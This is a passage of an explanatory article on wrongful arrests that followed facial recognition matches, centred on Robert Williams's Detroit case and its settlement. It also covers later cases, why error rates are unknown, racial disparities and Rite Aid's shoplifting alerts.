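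The examiner, Jennifer Coulson, then had to compare the candidates by eye. In *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2023), she describes checking the eyes, nose, mouth and ears in turn. She says the right person is usually among the first 25 candidates when the image is clear, but she typically looks through as many as 150 when it is poor. She writes up only the comparisons that produce a lead, so there is no record of how closely other candidates resembled the thief.

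Coulson recorded the quality of the Shinola image as "poor" and noted that the hairline, ears, eyebrows, jawline and overall shape of the face were obstructed or not visible. A supervisor approved the lead four minutes after receiving it. The report to Detroit carried a warning in bold capitals that it was not a positive identification and did not amount to probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. According to the complaint, the report left out the similarity score and the other candidates.

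### Why the line-up was weak confirmation

Detective Donald Bussa, who had taken over the case, put Williams's current licence photograph in a line-up with five others in July 2019. A salesperson had spoken with the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but Shinola did not want to make its employees appear in court. Police instead showed the photographs to a security contractor who had only watched the video. She knew that face recognition had produced a suspect. She compared the photographs with a still she had brought and picked Williams after seven minutes.

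Her choice added almost no evidence against Williams, because she was working from the same footage as the software. Even a real eyewitness's choice from that line-up would have been weak confirmation. Kovera (2023), a psychologist who gave evidence for Williams, points out in *Report on Eyewitness Identification Issues* that the software had selected him for his resemblance to the thief. Police chose the other five people, known as fillers, in another way, so they were likely to look less like the thief. A witness who picks the closest likeness will therefore tend to pick the software's candidate, whether or not he is guilty.

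In an example with invented numbers, police hold 1,000 line-ups, and the suspect is guilty in 100 of them. Witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time. They pick an innocent suspect 6% of the time if the suspect looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do, but 30% if the suspect is a look-alike.

| | Innocent suspects are no closer a likeness than the fillers | Innocent suspects are look-alikes |
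|---|---|---|
| Guilty suspects picked | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Innocent suspects picked | 54 of 900 | 270 of 900 |
| Share of picked suspects who are guilty | 53% | 18% |

Kovera argues that when a person is found by searching a huge database and there is no other evidence against them, even a positive identification is unconvincing, because the chance that they were guilty was low to begin with.

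Witnesses often pick someone even when the culprit is absent. In one experiment that Kovera cites, 38% of participants chose a wrong face from ten photographs although the person they were trying to match was standing in front of them. In another, researchers staged an act of vandalism, then held line-ups without the vandal. When the instructions implied that he was there, 78% of witnesses picked an innocent person, compared with 33% of those told he might not be.

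### The warrant, the arrest and Detroit's new rules

Bussa called the search result a "hit" in the warrant request. According to the complaint, Bussa did not mention there that the contractor had not witnessed the theft, that the image was poor, or that the match was to an expired licence. A magistrate approved the warrant in August 2019. The next month Detroit police stopped allowing face searches for non-violent thefts, but the warrant remained in force.

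On 9 January 2020 officers arrested Williams in his driveway in front of his wife and two young daughters. He spent about 30 hours in custody. When detectives showed him a still from the video, he held it next to his face, and they realised he was not the man in it. Prosecutors dismissed the charge two weeks after the arrest. The complaint says he was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft, which nobody had checked. Detroit's police chief at the time, James Craig, called the case "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work".

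In July 2019, before Williams's arrest, Detroit police also wrongly arrested a 27-year-old Black man after a face match. They jailed him for more than two days over a stolen phone, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit*. The search image was a distorted still that did not clearly show the thief's face. After Williams's arrest, the department adopted a face recognition policy that required three people to sign off, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024).

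The new policy did not prevent the 2023 arrest of Porcha Woodruff, a Black woman who was eight months pregnant. Police held her for 11 hours over a carjacking, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024) says that the detective's only evidence was a face match and a line-up based on it. This time an actual witness viewed the line-up, but still picked Woodruff, who looked like the suspect.

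Williams and the city settled in June 2024. Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000, according to White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, but did not admit liability. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) includes the new rules:

- Police may search only with still images, and only when investigating violent crimes or first-degree home invasions.
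- Two examiners and a supervisor must approve a lead. The accompanying paperwork must describe any flaws in the image and give the number and dates of other photographs of the same person in the database.
- A face match and a line-up are not enough for an arrest or a warrant request. Police need additional, independent and reliable evidence.
- Police cannot put someone in a photo line-up because of a face match alone, and cannot use the photograph that the software returned.
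- Only people who saw the suspect in person may view a line-up. An officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect must show them the photographs one at a time, and nobody may tell them about the match.

The rule requiring evidence before a line-up is probably the most important, because it stops police from using a witness to confirm a resemblance the software has already found. The order also required the department to audit arrests and warrants that followed face recognition leads between February 2017 and August 2023, and to notify prosecutors of any that lacked independent evidence. The court can enforce the settlement until June 2028. In December 2024 the ACLU knew of no other police department with equally strong protections.

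### Florida, North Dakota and Kentucky

Several recent cases come from the Jacksonville area of Florida. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office linked Jalil Richardson, who lives in Charlotte, North Carolina, to the sale of a stolen vehicle in 2025. According to *North Carolina man says AI misidentification led to wrongful arrest* (Oladeji, 2026), the face recognition software reported an 85% match. Richardson spent nearly three months in jail in North Carolina and Florida. His lawyer said work records placed him about 400 miles away at the time of the sale, and prosecutors dropped the charges about a year after the investigation began. The sheriff's office says the match was only one factor in the investigation.

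King explains that similarity scores are not probabilities and that each algorithm has its own scale. An 85% match therefore does not mean an 85% chance that the software has found the right person. A detective or magistrate who reads it that way may greatly overestimate the strength of the evidence.

In nearby Jacksonville Beach, police arrested a man named Dillon in 2023 for allegedly trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's. He told them he had been more than 300 miles away, but they relied on a face match to dispute his alibi, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. He was later cleared, and he sued in June 2026. In September, Payne (2026) reported another wrongful arrest by the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*. She calls the arrested man, who was 38, "Nick".

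The victims are not all Black. The Federation of American Scientists describes how police arrested a white grandmother from Tennessee for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She spent nearly six months in jail and lost her home because she could not pay her bills. In September 2026 she sued, alleging that North Dakota police had treated the face match as probable cause without corroborating it (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*).

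On 6 November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky allowed a wrongful-arrest suit over a face recognition match to proceed. Alain Vizcay Osorio had sued a detective in the city of Florence over his 2024 arrest for check fraud. Prosecutors had dropped the charges after he showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the check. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Judge S. Chad Meredith held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Meredith also refused, at this stage, to grant the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from being sued personally unless they violated clearly established law.

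The ruling allows the case to continue but does not decide whether Osorio's allegations are true, and the detective denies wrongdoing. Because it is a trial court's decision, it does not bind other courts. It also leaves open whether a line-up built around the match counts as corroboration, which matters more for cases like those of Williams and Woodruff. Under Detroit's rules, such a line-up is not enough for an arrest, but those rules apply only in Detroit.

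### Why nobody knows how often this happens

The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented US wrongful arrests by March 2026, mostly of Black people. In June 2026, CBS News put the number at more than a dozen. More cases could have come to light in those three months. Counts can also differ because organizations may disagree on whether face recognition caused an arrest when police say they had other evidence, and on what establishes the person's innocence.

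Both figures are probably too low. The ACLU's brief cites a Washington Post investigation that obtained records of more than 1,000 criminal cases in which police in 15 states had used face recognition. Police had routinely failed to tell defendants they had used it. People who don't know that software led police to them can't report a false match, and some may plead guilty to a minor charge to get out of jail.

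Calculating a rate of wrongful arrests would also require knowing how many arrests followed face searches and how many of the people arrested were innocent. According to the Federation of American Scientists, New York City's police made 2,878 such arrests in the first five years they used the technology. Dividing the nationwide count of known errors by one city's arrests would not give a meaningful rate. Counting dropped charges would not show how many people were innocent either, since prosecutors sometimes drop cases against guilty people.

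Craig once said that face recognition on its own would misidentify people 96% of the time, but that is not an estimate of how often it leads to wrongful arrests. When a system returns 243 people, at least 242 must be the wrong person, and police never arrest most of them. Detroit's audit is closer to what is needed to calculate a wrongful arrest rate because it starts with a log of searches. However, it checks whether police had enough evidence, not whether the person was innocent.

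### The defence of face searches

Police and vendors argue that a match is only a lead. In Williams's case, the state police had stated this in capital letters, and the vendor, DataWorks Plus, had told Detroit that some images might be "unsearchable" unless someone could correct their angle and lighting. After the case became public, a police spokesperson quoted by Good Morning America said the department does not arrest people based solely on face recognition. The spokesperson said the investigator had reviewed video, interviewed witnesses and conducted a line-up.

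This is a reasonable defence of the technology but a poor defence of this investigation. The search image came from the video, and the line-up tested the resemblance that the software had found. In this way, investigators can appear to have several pieces of evidence when they have only one. The complaint says that police took no statements from people who were in the store.

Defenders of face recognition can also point to crimes solved and victims found. The Federation of American Scientists reports that police in New Delhi used the technology to identify almost 3,000 missing children. A search can also clear a suspect by leading police to the real culprit, but counts of wrongful arrests don't include people who avoided arrest this way.

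Human witnesses also make many mistakes. Kovera cites records from nearly 17,000 real witnesses. Almost 40% of those who picked someone from a line-up chose a filler, a person known to be innocent. Mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to 79% of the first 200 wrongful convictions that DNA evidence overturned. Face recognition could therefore reduce wrongful arrests if it replaced weaker evidence or prompted better investigation. In the Detroit cases, however, police combined the two sources of error by asking someone to choose from a line-up that included a look-alike found by face recognition.

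### Where race can enter

All three people known to have been wrongly arrested in Detroit after false face matches were Black, according to the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy*. This alone does not show that the software was worse at recognising Black faces, because most of Detroit's residents are Black. Race could have affected who was wrongly arrested, in Detroit or elsewhere, in several ways.

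One possible factor in wrongful arrests is that false match rates differ by race, as government tests have found. In a 2019 study, King and his colleagues found that face recognition gave higher similarity scores to pairs of photographs of African Americans than to pairs of white people, even when the two photographs showed different people. Kovera concludes that if false matches are more common for Black faces, a match is weaker evidence against a Black suspect. We can't tell from Williams's case whether unequal rates contributed to his arrest, because the search was set up to return a long list of faces whatever the suspect's race.

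The gallery of photographs that the software searches can create a racial disparity even if the software works equally well for everyone. Police arrest Black Americans at a higher rate than white Americans, so Black people are over-represented in galleries of arrest photographs. Suppose a city has 14,000 Black residents and 86,000 others, and its gallery contains 4,000 of the Black residents and 6,000 of the others. The gallery then includes about 29% of Black residents and 7% of others, so an innocent Black resident is about four times as likely as another innocent resident to be in it and risk a false match.

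Searching driving licences spreads this risk more evenly but exposes far more innocent people to each search. Williams, who had never been convicted of a crime, was falsely matched through his licence photograph, so the over-representation of Black people in arrest photographs does not explain his case.

A falsely matched person is usually of the same race as the suspect, so the racial mix of the suspects police search for also affects who is falsely matched. That mix depends on who commits the crimes police investigate, which of those crimes cameras record, and when detectives decide to run a search.

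People then have to catch the software's mistakes, and they may defer to it instead. Police arrested Christopher Gatlin for an assault after running a face recognition search on a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the police had no good corroborating evidence, and he spent 17 months in jail. Checking may also be less reliable when the checker and the suspect are of different races, as they were when a white contractor picked Williams. Kovera cites a review of 39 articles which found that when the culprit was absent from a line-up, the ratio of mistaken picks to correct rejections was 56% higher for faces of another race.

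A 2022 study of arrests in general by Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues, as quoted by King, found "positive FRT effects on Black arrest rates and negative effects on White rates" (FRT is facial recognition technology). This would mean that the technology widens the racial gap in arrests, but the evidence for cause and effect is limited. Departments that choose to adopt face recognition may differ from others in ways that also affect whom they arrest. Face searches also lead to a small share of all arrests. New York made 2,878 such arrests over five years, compared with well over 100,000 arrests of all kinds in a typical year, so a large change in a city's overall arrest rates would probably have another cause. Arrest rates also can't show whether the people arrested were innocent.

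### Rite Aid's shoplifting alerts

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected repeat shoplifters. The Federation of American Scientists reports that staff confronted customers because of false matches, expelled some from stores and searched an 11-year-old girl. Rite Aid had used poor photographs and trained its employees badly.

In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission banned Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years. The agency found that false positive rates were higher in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities. Rite Aid had also installed the system mainly in areas with disproportionately non-white populations, so non-white customers were more likely to be scanned in the first place. A false alert needed less confirmation than a police match, because employees could act on it immediately, without a warrant or a line-up.
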